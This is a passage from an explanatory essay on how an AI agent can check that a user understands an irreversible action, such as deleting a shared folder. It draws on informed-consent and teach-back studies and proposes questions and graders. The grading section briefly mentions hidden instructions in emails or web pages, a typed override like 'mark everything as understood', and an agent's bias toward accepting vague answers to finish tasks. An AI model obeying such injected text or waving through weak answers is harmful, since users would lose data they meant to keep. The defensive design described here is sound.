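Patients probably find randomisation hard to grasp because they expect a doctor to choose their treatment. The bookkeeper made a similar mistake in believing there was a backup, since offices usually have one. Facts that contradict what people normally expect are therefore most worth testing.

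Tam and colleagues found no sign that understanding had improved in 30 years, and the newest large review doesn't settle whether it has improved since. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, covered 117 studies and reported that 39.4% of people understood randomisation and only 4.8% understood what a placebo is. But when they grouped the studies by countries' level of development, the figures for the three groups were 66%, 52% and 56% for randomisation and 25%, 43% and 64% for placebos. An overall average should fall between the group figures, but both averages are lower than all three, so the older figures seem safer to use.

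Averages also hide large differences between studies. According to *The reality of informed consent*, a review of research on patients' comprehension, the share of people who knew that taking part was voluntary ranged from 53.6% in one study to 96% in another. In a third study, it was 85% among urban participants and 21% among rural ones.

Some of these people had probably understood and then forgotten. Researchers have asked their questions as late as five years after the person signed, and Tam and colleagues found that fewer people could name a risk when more time had passed. Forgetting matters much less for an AI agent, which can ask seconds after showing the facts.

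### Why "Do you understand?" fails

Most people say they have understood whether or not they have, so asking them is the quickest check but an unreliable one. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a stroke-prevention trial (*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, 2026). Each person read one of three consent forms, then answered 14 questions about the trial without looking back at it.

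| Length of the form | Felt well informed | Average score | Knew the drug's most common risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pages | 93% | 66% | 31% |
| 14 pages | 96% | 79% | 68% |
| 3 pages | 96% | 69% | 57% |

Readers of the longest form felt about as well informed as readers of the shorter forms, but fewer than a third of the longest form's readers knew the most common risk. They may have been content with a rough idea because they had nothing at stake, but even people with more at stake wouldn't know which facts they had missed.

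People's ratings of their own understanding are more useful when they rate each topic separately. In *A survey of study participants' understanding of informed consent*, 199 people in an acupuncture trial rated their overall understanding at 4.2 out of 5, but their understanding of the risks at 3.8 and of which treatments were experimental at 3.7. Women in the diabetes research described in *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* were also less sure about the risks than about most other topics, though their self-ratings averaged about 92 out of 100. A low rating is a good reason to explain a topic again, but a high rating is poor evidence that the person understood it.

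The closest evidence on AI agents comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden mistake. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in each program, they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

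Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes. After each task, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where a mistake remained, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants had fixed the mistake and 4.12 when they hadn't. Yet the share who fixed the mistake ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

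Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of the hidden mistakes, up from 28%, perhaps partly because of practice, but their average confidence hardly changed. Their answers to an agent's "Are you sure?" would have been of little use before or after the feedback.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden mistake and missed the other. They rated themselves about 0.9 points out of 5 more thorough on the task where they fixed the mistake. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than people who gave themselves low ones. An agent would need to know each user's usual rating to interpret a new one, and users would soon learn which rating let them continue.

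These were short exercises with little at stake, and reviewing code differs from approving a deletion, so the exact rates won't carry over to agent approvals. But confidence probably won't predict success there either, because the consent studies found much the same thing in a very different setting.

### Recognising, recalling and applying a fact

Nishimura and colleagues found that most researchers write their own questions for each trial. Three established instruments (standard sets of questions) show the main alternatives.

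The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire has two parts. In the first, people mark 20 statements about the trial as "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". A correct answer scores 100, "unsure" 50 and a wrong answer 0, and the overall score for this part is the average. In the second part, people rate their own understanding of 14 topics from 1 to 5, so researchers can compare what people know with what they think they know.

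An average score is fine for comparing two consent forms, but it is a poor basis for letting an agent act because it can hide a serious misunderstanding. A bookkeeper who got 19 of 20 statements right would score 95, even if the one they got wrong was about the backup.

The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) is an interview that takes about five minutes. The interviewer asks ten questions, such as what the study is for, what could go wrong and whether the person has to take part, and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2. People with low scores can then have a fuller assessment.

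The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) is a fuller interview that takes 15 to 20 minutes. The interviewer explains the study a piece at a time and asks the person to put each piece into their own words. The interviewer also asks questions to find out whether the person sees that the facts apply to them, how they weigh the options and whether they can state a choice. These four abilities are scored separately, and there is no overall pass mark.

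Clinicians use both interviews to judge whether someone is capable of making a decision, for example when the person has dementia. An agent has no business judging that. But developers can borrow the kinds of question, which differ in what the person has to do:

| What the person does | Question for the bookkeeper | How someone could get it right without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a fact | Is there a backup of this folder, yes or no? | By guessing, half the time |
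| Recalls a fact | What did the backup check find? | By repeating the words on the screen |
| Applies a fact | If a colleague needs one of these files on Monday, what can they do? | By a lucky guess, if there are options to choose from |

People do better when they can recognise the answer than when they have to produce it. In Tam and colleagues' review, 67.0% understood the risks but only 54.9% could name one, although the two figures come from partly different studies. People also did worse on open questions about the study's purpose, their freedom to withdraw and whether taking part was voluntary. Tam and colleagues suspect that fixed options make understanding look better than it is. Open questions may make it look worse, because some people can't easily put what they know into words.

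Applying a fact to oneself is harder still. Patients may know that a treatment is experimental and still feel certain that it will help them. More than a third of the people in Tam and colleagues' review didn't understand that the treatment might not work. Similarly, the bookkeeper could repeat that nobody can restore the files and still assume that IT could restore something as important as tax records.

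In most consent studies, people answer questions from memory. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may measure recall rather than comprehension, though the two are correlated. An agent has little reason to test memory, because the user decides straight away. It can leave the facts on the screen and ask a question that the user can't answer by copying them.

### What raises the scores

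Nishimura and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve understanding. The last column of the table gives the average gain in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically differ from one another.

| Method | Trialled | Significantly improved understanding | Average gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and other multimedia | 16 | 5 | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) |
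| Better consent forms | 22 | 9 | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) |
| Test with feedback | 3 | 1 | Not calculated |
| Other | 7 | 2 | Not calculated |

The average that puts better forms far ahead covers only half of the trials of forms, and their results differed enormously. It also depends heavily on people who were only imagining that they might join a trial. Their gain was 2.23, compared with 0.57 among people making a real decision, and the interval for the second figure includes zero. The figure for longer discussions is uncertain too, because it is 0.53 in the paper's summary and 1.03 in its main text.

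For their experiment, Emanuel and colleagues cut the 21-page form to 14 pages using shorter sentences and simpler words, put the risks in tables and added a timeline. The three-page form had similarly plain wording, but its readers scored about the same as readers of the original. Cutting a form helps up to a point, after which people lose details they need.

Newer reviews favour methods that require people to participate actively. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, reports that patients' comprehension improved with 11 of 13 interactive digital tools and with all three methods in which staff tested patients or had them explain things back. Gains in later recall were less consistent.

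In *Digital tools in the informed consent process*, 13 of 14 interactive tools for surgery and other procedures showed some benefit, compared with 16 of 22 videos. A tool would count as beneficial even if it only made patients more satisfied.

Video alone has weaker results. In the trial reported in *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video*, young people who watched a video and those who had the usual explanation both averaged 25.4. About 15% of participants didn't understand why they were signing the consent form. Video may be more useful for people who can't read. According to *Electronic informed consent*, a review of consent on screens, it greatly improved their understanding and recall.

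Some of the interactive tools quiz people as they go, so it is hard to tell whether the questions or the clearer explanations improve understanding. Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, also found that researchers had evaluated few interactive tools in ordinary care.

#### Learning the facts or learning the test

The best result for a test with feedback comes from a 1983 trial with 100 elderly volunteers. Those who got any question wrong had to retake the quiz, up to three times. They averaged 89%, compared with 69% for people who took it once.

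If the final score came from the same quiz people had just repeated, part of the 20-point gain may come from people who learned which answers to give but not the facts. According to Nishimura and colleagues, the trial didn't find a significant benefit for later retention. That fits this explanation, but people also forget things they once understood.

A small trial with psychiatric patients gives another reason for caution. Staff read the consent form aloud and asked two groups questions along the way. They waited for patients in one group to answer before giving the correct answer, and gave it to the other group immediately. Both groups scored about ten points higher than patients who heard no questions, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. If the gain was real, hearing the facts twice may have helped as much as having to answer.

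Many other studies of tests with feedback retested only the people who failed the first time. Their scores would tend to rise even if nobody learned anything, because some of them had been unlucky in their first guesses.

When researchers repeat a quiz and scores rise, they can't tell whether people understand the trial better or have just learned the quiz. In *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*, for example, Chaisson, Kass and colleagues (2011) gave participants a 20-question true/false quiz every six months during a three-year trial in Botswana. A cleaner test would use new questions about the same facts.

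This problem is especially serious for agents. Someone who deletes a folder every week and sees the same question each time will soon learn where the right answer is, just as people learn to click "Approve".

### Trials that admit only people who pass

Some trials require volunteers to pass a comprehension test before enrolling. This is especially common in HIV vaccine research, where volunteers who mistakenly think an experimental vaccine already protects them may take more risks.

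In Kenya, researchers preparing for HIV vaccine trials required volunteers to answer at least eight of ten questions correctly before they could sign the consent form. Volunteers had two attempts, according to *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*. *Young at risk-people in Maputo City, Mozambique, present a high willingness* describes a similar study that also required people to pass a comprehension test before signing.

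A pass mark of eight out of ten lets people pass with any two answers wrong. That may be acceptable if some questions cover minor details, but not if each one tests a key fact.

*Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study* describes a stricter rule, used in a Nairobi study in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers with malaria. Volunteers had to get every question right within three attempts. They had received the written information at least a day earlier and discussed the study one to one with a doctor. After each attempt, they could ask for an explanation of anything they hadn't understood.

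None of the 146 volunteers got everything right the first time, and 55% needed all three attempts. A question that everyone gets wrong may be badly worded, so a result like this is a reason to check the test too. But people can also easily miss one fact among many, even after a careful explanation. Everyone seems to have passed in the end, so the test mainly made people go over the study again rather than keeping them out.

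Passing a comprehension test on the third attempt is weaker evidence of understanding than passing on the first, particularly if the questions stay the same. People may have worked out the answers by elimination rather than by listening to the explanation.

Admission tests also make a trial's participants look better informed than volunteers in general. If the test turns away everyone who fails, the people who remain will have a higher average score even if nobody has learned anything. A developer's report that 100% of completed deletions followed a correct answer would be misleading in the same way if it left out the users who gave up.

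### Guessing and retakes

Someone who guesses on a question with four options has a 25% chance of getting it right. With three such questions, the chance of guessing all three is ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1.6%. True/false questions are much easier to guess. On the 20-question true/false quiz in Botswana, a person who knew ten answers and guessed the other ten would score 15 on average.

Retakes change these figures a great deal. Suppose a user knows nothing, has three attempts at three four-option questions, and sees after each attempt which answers were wrong. If the questions are new each time, the user has a 4.6% chance of passing by luck. If they are the same, the user can rule out the options that failed and has a 42% chance. If the agent also reveals the right answers, as it should when it corrects a mistake, anyone who remembers them can pass a repeat of the same test.

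The 1.6% also applies only to people who know none of the answers. A bookkeeper who is right about the tax records and the colleagues but has no idea about the backup needs only one lucky guess, so a quarter of such people would pass. Adding questions about other facts doesn't help. If one fact matters much more than the rest, it makes sense to ask about it twice in different ways.

More questions also stop more people who do understand. Someone who knows the answers to three questions but misreads one question in ten will get all three right only 73% of the time. For most actions, one or two good questions are probably better than three mediocre ones.

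People with a false belief don't usually guess. A bookkeeper who is sure that IT keeps backups will choose that answer if it is on the list, so including a wrong answer that matches the false belief can reveal it far more often than if people were guessing.

### Writing the questions

A coding task in Dissanayake and colleagues' study is a good model for writing a question. The program had to calculate what a customer owed, but it had a hidden mistake: it ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake immediately, since the balance should be zero, whereas testing it with a cancelled charge revealed nothing, because the program handled those correctly. In 23 of the 71 cases, people's extra checking was only general, such as running the supplied example again.

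A comprehension question has to work like the refund test. It is useful only if someone with the false belief would answer differently from someone who understands. This question for the bookkeeper fails:

> Do you understand that deleting "Accounts" is permanent?
>
> Yes / No

Asking users whether they understand that deleting a folder is permanent shows them which answer is expected, so everyone who wants to continue will press "Yes". A bookkeeper who expects IT to have a backup can also press it honestly, since they may think "permanent" only means that the folder won't be in the recycle bin.

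A better question asks about a consequence:

> Suppose you delete "Accounts" now. On Monday, a colleague needs a file that was in it. What can they do?
>
> - Open their own copy, which is still on the server
> - Get it back from the recycle bin
> - Ask IT to restore it from a backup
> - Manage without it, because nobody can get it back
> - I'm not sure

To choose the fourth answer for the right reason, the bookkeeper must know both that colleagues lose the files and that nobody can restore them. Each of the first three answers matches a mistake a sensible person might make, so a wrong choice also shows the agent what to explain. For example, if the bookkeeper chooses the first, the agent should explain that everyone uses the same copy. It should then ask a new question, because the bookkeeper may be wrong about the backup too.

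The question doesn't mention the tax records because that would reveal that they are in the folder, which is the third key fact and needs its own question. The "I'm not sure" option lets people admit uncertainty instead of guessing. The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire gives half marks for that answer, but before a deletion the agent should treat it as a request for an explanation.

Developers can find good wrong answers by asking a few users the question without options and collecting their mistakes. The right answer shouldn't stand out as the longest or most alarming. If the most alarming option is always correct, users will learn to choose it without reading. When colleagues do have their own copies, the first option should be the right one.

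The agent should also vary the situation in the question and the order of the options from one deletion to the next. It could ask what happens when an auditor requests a document, or what the bookkeeper would do after noticing on Friday that the wrong folder was deleted. A model can write these variations, but the correct answer has to come from the backup system and the sharing settings.

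## Asking people to explain it back

A multiple-choice question can reveal only the mistakes its writer thought of. Someone with a false belief that isn't on the list will pick the nearest option or guess. In teach-back, people say in their own words what they think will happen, so their answers can reveal mistakes that nobody expected, though they are harder to judge than a choice from a list.

### How clinicians do it

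The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, AHRQ, teaches clinicians roughly this procedure:

1. Explain one small piece of information in plain words.
2. Take responsibility for the explanation, for example by saying "I want to make sure I explained things clearly".
3. Ask the patient to say it back in their own words. "Does that make sense?" doesn't count.
4. If they got something wrong, explain that part again in a different way.
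5. Ask again, and move on to the next piece once they have it right.

Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, call the sentence in step 2 a "framing statement" and treat it as essential to the method. It presents the exercise as a test of the clinician's explanation, which gives patients less reason to hide their confusion, as many do. Coleman (2026), in *Does that make sense?*, quotes a patient whose mind goes "completely blank" when the doctor asks for questions, and who then smiles and says nothing to avoid looking stupid.

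The corrections in step 4 can be short. In *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) found that patients often had only part of the summary wrong, such as how many times a day to take a medicine. Repeating the whole explanation would have made the one detail they needed hard to notice.

Teach-back isn't a memory test, so patients may look at a leaflet as long as they don't read it out.

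AHRQ also has model questions for consent. Clinicians ask patients what will happen during the procedure, what good results they expect and how likely those results are, what the risks and alternatives are, and what might happen without treatment. An agent could adapt the last question by asking the bookkeeper what would happen if the folder stayed. The answer might show that the bookkeeper thinks deleting it is the only way to free up storage.

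Clinicians sometimes ask patients to demonstrate a task rather than describe it. Many patients who can state the right dose of a medicine still measure it incorrectly. In one study of 42 people with lung disease, 86% used an inhaler correctly after one round of teaching and demonstration, and all of them did after a second. Before an irreversible action, an agent could similarly ask a bookkeeper who is counting on a backup to open one file from it. If the bookkeeper can't find the backup, they will see that they were wrong to count on it.

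### What the trials found

*Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, including nine randomised trials, and 19 of the 20 had positive results. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because the reviewers rated seven of the studies weak and only four strong, and none of the 20 checked whether staff had carried out teach-back as intended. Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished.

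In many of the studies, patients received much more than a request to explain something back. In one trial, women with breast cancer attended 8 to 11 sessions of up to two hours each. Afterwards they averaged 62.9 on a happiness scale, compared with 29.8 in the control group. Because the sessions also provided so much teaching and company, we can't tell how much explaining back contributed.

An agent has only a minute or two to check understanding, so studies of short conversations are more relevant. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink, Prochazka and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial at seven US veterans' hospitals. Patients gave consent through a computer system, and those in one group couldn't sign until they had satisfactorily explained the key points. Everyone then answered 23 to 26 questions about their operation.

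Mahajan and colleagues studied teach-back in a Dutch emergency department. Doctors discharged the first group of patients as usual. With the second group, a nurse then used teach-back to go over the diagnosis, the treatment, the follow-up appointments and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. A researcher questioned both groups on the same four topics.

In *The "teach-back" method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (2022), Seely, Higgs and colleagues had 34 volunteers play patients who needed their gallbladders removed and medical students play the surgeons.

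| | Fink and colleagues | Mahajan and colleagues | Seely and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 575 surgical patients | 483 emergency patients | 34 volunteers |
| Randomised | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measure | Average score | Share with a gap in understanding | Average score out of 10 |
| With teach-back | 71.4% | 11.9% | 8.35 |
| Without | 68.2% | 49.0% | 7.38 |
| Extra time | 2.6 minutes | 1 minute 39 seconds | 2 minutes 27 seconds |

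Fink and colleagues' trial is the best guide for an agent, because patients had to explain the key points before they could go ahead. The gain was only 3.2 percentage points, less than one question on a test of that length, and patients who had given a satisfactory explanation still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. The questions may have covered facts that patients hadn't had to explain, or clinicians may have accepted vague answers, but the average score doesn't show which.

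The emergency patients improved far more, but the researcher asked them about topics they had just rehearsed with the nurse. The volunteers with gallstones also heard the key points a second time, which may explain part of their gain.

A general request to explain something back can miss gaps in understanding. In the volunteers' quiz, only 5 of the 34 knew that diarrhoea or other bowel changes are common after the operation. All five were in the teach-back group, but the other 12 people in that group got the question wrong even though they had explained the risks, benefits and alternatives twice. An agent that asks "What will happen?" therefore has to compare the reply with its list of key facts and ask about any that the user left out.

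People also can't explain back what nobody has told them. In 37% of conversations at the Dutch hospital, doctors didn't mention which symptoms meant the patient should come back.

#### Later retention

The benefit fades over the following days. When Mahajan and colleagues telephoned patients two to four days later, the share of the teach-back group with a gap in understanding had risen from 11.9% to 34.1%, compared with 53.1% among the other patients. Talevski and colleagues describe a study in which two groups watched the same videos about diabetes, and one also did teach-back. The teach-back group recalled more than the other group immediately afterwards, but not after two weeks. Another trial, with three teaching sessions, still found better knowledge of diabetes after six weeks.

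For an agent, a user's forgetting matters mainly with standing permissions. A user who could explain the limits of "Always allow" in March may have forgotten them by June, so the agent should ask for an explanation again when it renews the permission.

#### Health and decisions

Whether teach-back improves people's health is less clear. In Talevski and colleagues' review, two studies of heart-failure patients found slightly fewer returns to hospital, but neither was randomised and both were rated weak. The review by Seely, Higgs and Nigh cites two other heart-failure studies in which patients learned more but returned to hospital about as often. It also cites a pooled analysis in which teach-back at discharge cut returns within 30 days by 45%, but the set of trials was limited and had a high risk of selection bias.

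For an agent, the outcome that matters is whether people regret their decisions, and the consent trials provide little evidence about it. Seely and colleagues told their volunteers to agree to the operation whatever they heard. In Fink and colleagues' trial, the quality of decision-making got similar ratings in both groups.

Evidence on surgical consent is limited. Seely, Higgs and Nigh found only three studies. Two report on the same trial, and the third used a true/false test with feedback instead of teach-back.

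### How rarely people use it

Clinicians use teach-back far less than they believe. For *Perception Versus Reality* (2019), Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues recorded 80 visits with 16 trainee doctors near Atlanta. The trainees thought teach-back was important and believed they used it in about 60% of visits, but the recordings showed it in only two (2.5%). After an hour of training, they used it in 53% of visits, though six of the 16 still never did.

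Research staff also give favourable accounts of their own practice. In a survey by O' Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues (2021), *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 101 of 115 staff in Ireland and the UK said they check that people understand before they join a study. Of those 101, 88% said they ask participants whether they have understood, and only 35% said they use teach-back. O' Sullivan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions, in which nearly 83% contained no check. The recordings involved different people, and staff who answer a survey about consent probably care about it more than most, so the gap doesn't show how honestly staff described their practice.

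Feinberg and colleagues' recordings also suggest how teach-back can become a formality. After the training, nearly every patient explained the plan back correctly, and no trainee had to correct a misunderstanding. By comparison, about half of the patients in the Dutch hospital had some gap in understanding after an ordinary discharge. The American patients may have understood better, but the trainees also asked broad questions such as "can you basically tell me what the plan is?", which a patient can answer well while missing an important detail. Two patients replied only "I'm good" and "Everything is good", which an agent should treat as no answer.

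According to the American Academy of Family Physicians, many doctors avoid teach-back because they lack training, worry about time or fear that patients will take offence. Developers can get around the lack of training by having the software start the conversation every time, but the conversation still takes time. At $60 an hour, the extra 2.6 minutes in the surgical trial would cost $2.60. If a check prevents a mistake in 0.3% of cases, as in the earlier calculation, it breaks even when the mistake would cost about $870. Typing two sentences to an agent should take less time than talking with a surgeon, but teach-back is still too slow for small purchases.

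### Reading back and explaining back

Pilots and air traffic controllers use a similar-looking procedure called read-back. When a controller gives an altitude or a runway, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for errors. A pilot who heard 19,000 feet instead of 9,000 will repeat the wrong number, and the controller can correct it before the aircraft climbs. Pilots use standard phrases instead of their own words, which makes a wrong number easier to notice.

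A correct read-back shows that the pilot heard the words, but not how the crew understood them. At Tenerife in 1977, a controller gave a KLM crew the route to follow after take-off, and the co-pilot read it back correctly. The captain, who seems to have taken the message as permission to go, was already starting the take-off. The aircraft hit another jumbo jet on the runway, and 583 people died. The crash had several causes, including fog and radio interference, but the accurate read-back did not correct the captain's belief.

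Read-back is still the better method for names and numbers. If a user dictates a bank account number, the agent needs the exact digits, not a paraphrase. Typing the name of a database before deleting it works much the same way and has the same weakness. The surgical trial called its method "repeat back", but patients had to use their own words, so it was a form of teach-back.

### The shared folder

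Suppose the bookkeeper skims the approval screen for "Accounts" and presses "Delete for everyone". The screen said that four colleagues would lose the files too, but the bookkeeper believes that everyone has a copy of the folder on their own laptop. The agent asks one more question before it deletes anything:

> I want to be sure I explained this well. If a colleague asks you on Monday what happened to "Accounts", what will you tell them?

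The bookkeeper types, "That I cleared it off the server to free up space. They don't need to do anything, they've still got it on their laptops."

The first sentence is right, so the agent leaves it alone and deals with the second:

> It will free up space, but I wasn't clear enough about the laptops. They only display what is on the server, so none of you has a separate copy. Suppose one of your colleagues saved an invoice in "Accounts" this morning. What happens when they try to open it next week?

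"Oh. It'll be gone for them as well," the bookkeeper writes. "They'd have to ask IT to restore it."

The agent has now repaired the mistake about the colleagues, but the reply has revealed another one:

> Yes, it will be gone for them as well. But IT won't be able to restore it. I checked, and the backup system doesn't cover this folder. If the auditor calls in March, what will you still have from "Accounts"?

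"Nothing," the bookkeeper answers, "and last year's tax records are in there. Archive it instead."

The agent never asked whether the bookkeeper thought there were copies on laptops, and a developer might not have thought to list that belief as an option. The belief came out because the bookkeeper had to describe the situation. Each new question also used a new situation, so the bookkeeper couldn't answer by repeating the correction.

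The conversation would have worked just as well if the bookkeeper had replied, "Nothing, but I've already saved the tax records elsewhere, so go ahead." The agent would then only need to find out whether the bookkeeper was allowed to decide for their colleagues.

UnityPoint's *10 Elements of Competence for Using Teach-back Effectively* advises clinicians to document how the patient responded. The agent should likewise save the bookkeeper's replies with the approval. Anyone who reads the log after a dispute can then see what the bookkeeper expected to happen.

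All of this depends on the agent judging free-text answers correctly, which is a problem of its own.

### Two versions that fail

In the first bad version, the agent gives away the answer:

> Please confirm in your own words that deleting "Accounts" removes the files for your four colleagues too, and that nobody can restore them.

The bookkeeper types, "Confirmed, my colleagues lose the files too and nobody can restore them," and the agent deletes the folder. The agent asked for an answer in the bookkeeper's own words, but its request already contained the answer. The exchange would look like an excellent check in the log, but the bookkeeper may still think the colleagues will lose only the server's copy and can keep working from the copies on their laptops.

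In the second bad version, the question is fine, but the agent accepts a copied answer. It asks, "What will happen when I delete this folder?" The approval screen is still open, and the bookkeeper copies a sentence from it without changing "you" to "I": "You and four colleagues will lose every file in it." The agent replies, "That's right," and goes ahead.

AHRQ warns that patients who repeat the clinician's words may not have understood them. They may also have understood and seen no reason to rephrase a clear sentence, so the agent shouldn't treat a user's repetition of its wording as a wrong answer. It should then ask what the colleagues will find when they open their laptops on Monday. Hiding the approval screen would stop users from copying its wording, but it would also turn the question into a test of memory.

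### Whether the question is demeaning

A user who asks an AI agent to delete a folder may resent having to explain the request back to it. Doctors have the same worry about asking patients to explain things back, but the evidence on how patients react is fairly reassuring.

Prochazka, Fink and colleagues (2014), in *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent*, surveyed the patients from the surgical trial. Of those who had to explain the key points, 90% strongly agreed that they were satisfied with the consent process, compared with 87% of the others, a difference that could be chance. In the same two groups, 80% and 69% strongly agreed that they had heard the right amount about alternatives to surgery. That was the only clear difference among seven comparisons, so it may also be chance. There was no sign that patients felt insulted.

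Volunteers in Seely and colleagues' role-play trusted the surgeon slightly more after teach-back, at 3.92 on a four-point scale compared with 3.51. But people who dislike being questioned may not have volunteered. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that some patients declined to join their study because it felt like a test or because they feared making mistakes.

How the request is worded probably matters. The *Teach Back Guide* (2025) cites a study by Kemp and colleagues that, according to its title, found that patients prefer a collaborative form of "tell back". The two instances of teach-back that Feinberg and colleagues recorded before the training were more like an oral exam. One trainee asked, "How did I say take it?" After the training, trainees were more likely to begin with something like "I know we talked about a lot".

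But patients in these studies were answering a person, usually about a new diagnosis or an operation. To someone who reads "I want to be sure I explained this well" from an agent every week, it will sound formulaic.

The agent can also check understanding by asking for something the user would have to write anyway, which is more useful to them than taking a test. AHRQ suggests that a clinician offer to type up the plan as the patient describes it, so that the patient can take it home. The bookkeeper's agent could offer to warn the four colleagues and ask what the message should tell them about their files. A draft beginning "You'll still have your copies" would reveal the mistake.

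Sometimes the user has already explained everything. If the bookkeeper's first message was "Delete Accounts for all five of us, I know there's no backup, and I've moved the tax records to the audit folder", the agent should check that the records are there and skip the questions.

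## Judging the answer and deciding whether to act

The agent had to spot a false belief in the bookkeeper's ordinary remark that the colleagues had "still got it on their laptops". A grader (a model that marks answers) can do this by comparing the reply with each key fact in turn. The software then applies fixed rules to decide whether the marks allow the deletion.

### Marking one fact at a time

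For each key fact, the grader chooses one of four marks:

- Yes, if the answer shows that the person knows the fact.
- No, if the answer leaves the fact out.
- Contradicted, if the person believes something that can't be true alongside it.
- Unclear, if a reader could take the answer either way.

The grader also has to quote the words behind every mark except "no". A plain text search can confirm that the quotation appears in the answer, which catches a grader that makes one up. The bookkeeper's first reply, which said that the folder was off the server and that the colleagues still had it on their laptops, would get these marks:

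| Key fact | Mark | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| Four colleagues lose the files too | Contradicted | "they've still got it on their laptops" |
| Nobody can restore the files | No | None |
| Last year's tax records are among the files | No | None |

The agent has to explain a fact that the answer contradicts, but it should only ask about one that the answer leaves out, because the bookkeeper may know about the tax records and have had no reason to mention them. If the bookkeeper had written "IT will sort it out if anyone complains", the mark for the second fact would be "unclear". They may expect IT to restore the files or just to deal with the complaints, and a grader limited to yes or no would have to guess which.

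The deletion needs a "yes" for every fact the agent tests. If a later reply contradicts an earlier one, the later mark should count.

A separate grader should judge the user's reply, rather than the agent that proposed the deletion. That agent's training has probably rewarded it for finishing tasks, so it may accept a vague answer too readily. It may also have read a web page or an email containing hidden instructions. The grader needs only the key facts, the question and the reply, and it should have no tools. It must treat the reply purely as text to grade, in case someone types "mark everything as understood".

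Separating the two doesn't help if the agent misread the backup system, because the grader will then mark a correct answer as contradicted.

### How well models grade

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two fairly cheap AI models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. The choice of grader explained 0.2% of the variation in scores, while differences between the answers explained 95.6%. More expensive models gave much the same marks.

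Lin then regraded 12 of the questions with less guidance. On a scale where 1 means the graders are interchangeable, agreement was 0.880 with the full scoring guide and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The graders could still tell good answers from bad on a maths question, which they could solve themselves. On questions they could not settle without the official answer, the score gaps between answers shrank to about a third.

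The grader can't determine by reasoning alone whether a folder has a backup, so the developer should give it the result of the backup check. The developer can probably use a cheap model, since better reasoning wouldn't help.

Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right. In Lin's study, the graders gave blank sheets zero and the official answers 99% of full marks on average, but no human marked the answers. AI models wrote all the other answers, whereas people replying to an agent will write things like "gone for them too i guess". *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), which deals with short answers, warns that model graders can be inconsistent and that harmless rewording can change their marks. A developer can test for this by rewording one correct answer in ten ways and checking that all ten get the same marks.

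### Questions written by a model

In *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials* (2024), Gao, Varshney and colleagues had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from cancer trial consent forms. In *AI meets informed consent* (2025), an editorial on the study, Waters reports high agreement between the model's answers and those of crowdsourced human annotators.

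That is decent evidence that the answers GPT-4 marked as correct usually were correct. It doesn't show that the questions identify people who have misunderstood, because a question can have its correct answer marked and still be so easy that everyone passes. In more than 80% of survey responses, people also said that GPT-4's summary of one trial had improved their understanding, but people's own reports of understanding are a poor guide to what they know.

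Waters warns that models can produce plausible but false statements, and notes that review boards check even consent materials that people write. An agent that writes a question seconds before a deletion can't wait for a board. The developer can instead have people approve questions for each kind of action in advance, with blanks that the software fills in from the backup system or the sharing settings.

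A second model can also check the first one's work. In *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026), one model wrote guides describing answers that deserve full, partial or no credit. Another model checked the guides for faults, such as overlap between the categories, and wrote a critique when it found one. A developer can test a comprehension question by having a model answer it twice, once as someone who knows there is no backup and once as someone who believes there is one. If both answers would get the same mark, the developer can discard the question.

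### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 people who approve a certain kind of deletion understand it. The check passes 95% of those 700 and 20% of the other 300:

| | Understand | Don't understand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 665 | 60 | 725 |
| Fail | 35 | 240 | 275 |

Of the 725 people who pass, 665 understand, which is 91.7%. A pass therefore raises the chance that someone understands from 70% to about 92%. In general:

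chance of understanding after a pass = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of people who understand, *s* is the share of those people who pass, and *f* is the share of the others who pass. About one in 12 people who pass still doesn't understand. That error rate may be acceptable for a $200 purchase but not for a company's only database.

A lenient grader makes a pass worth much less:

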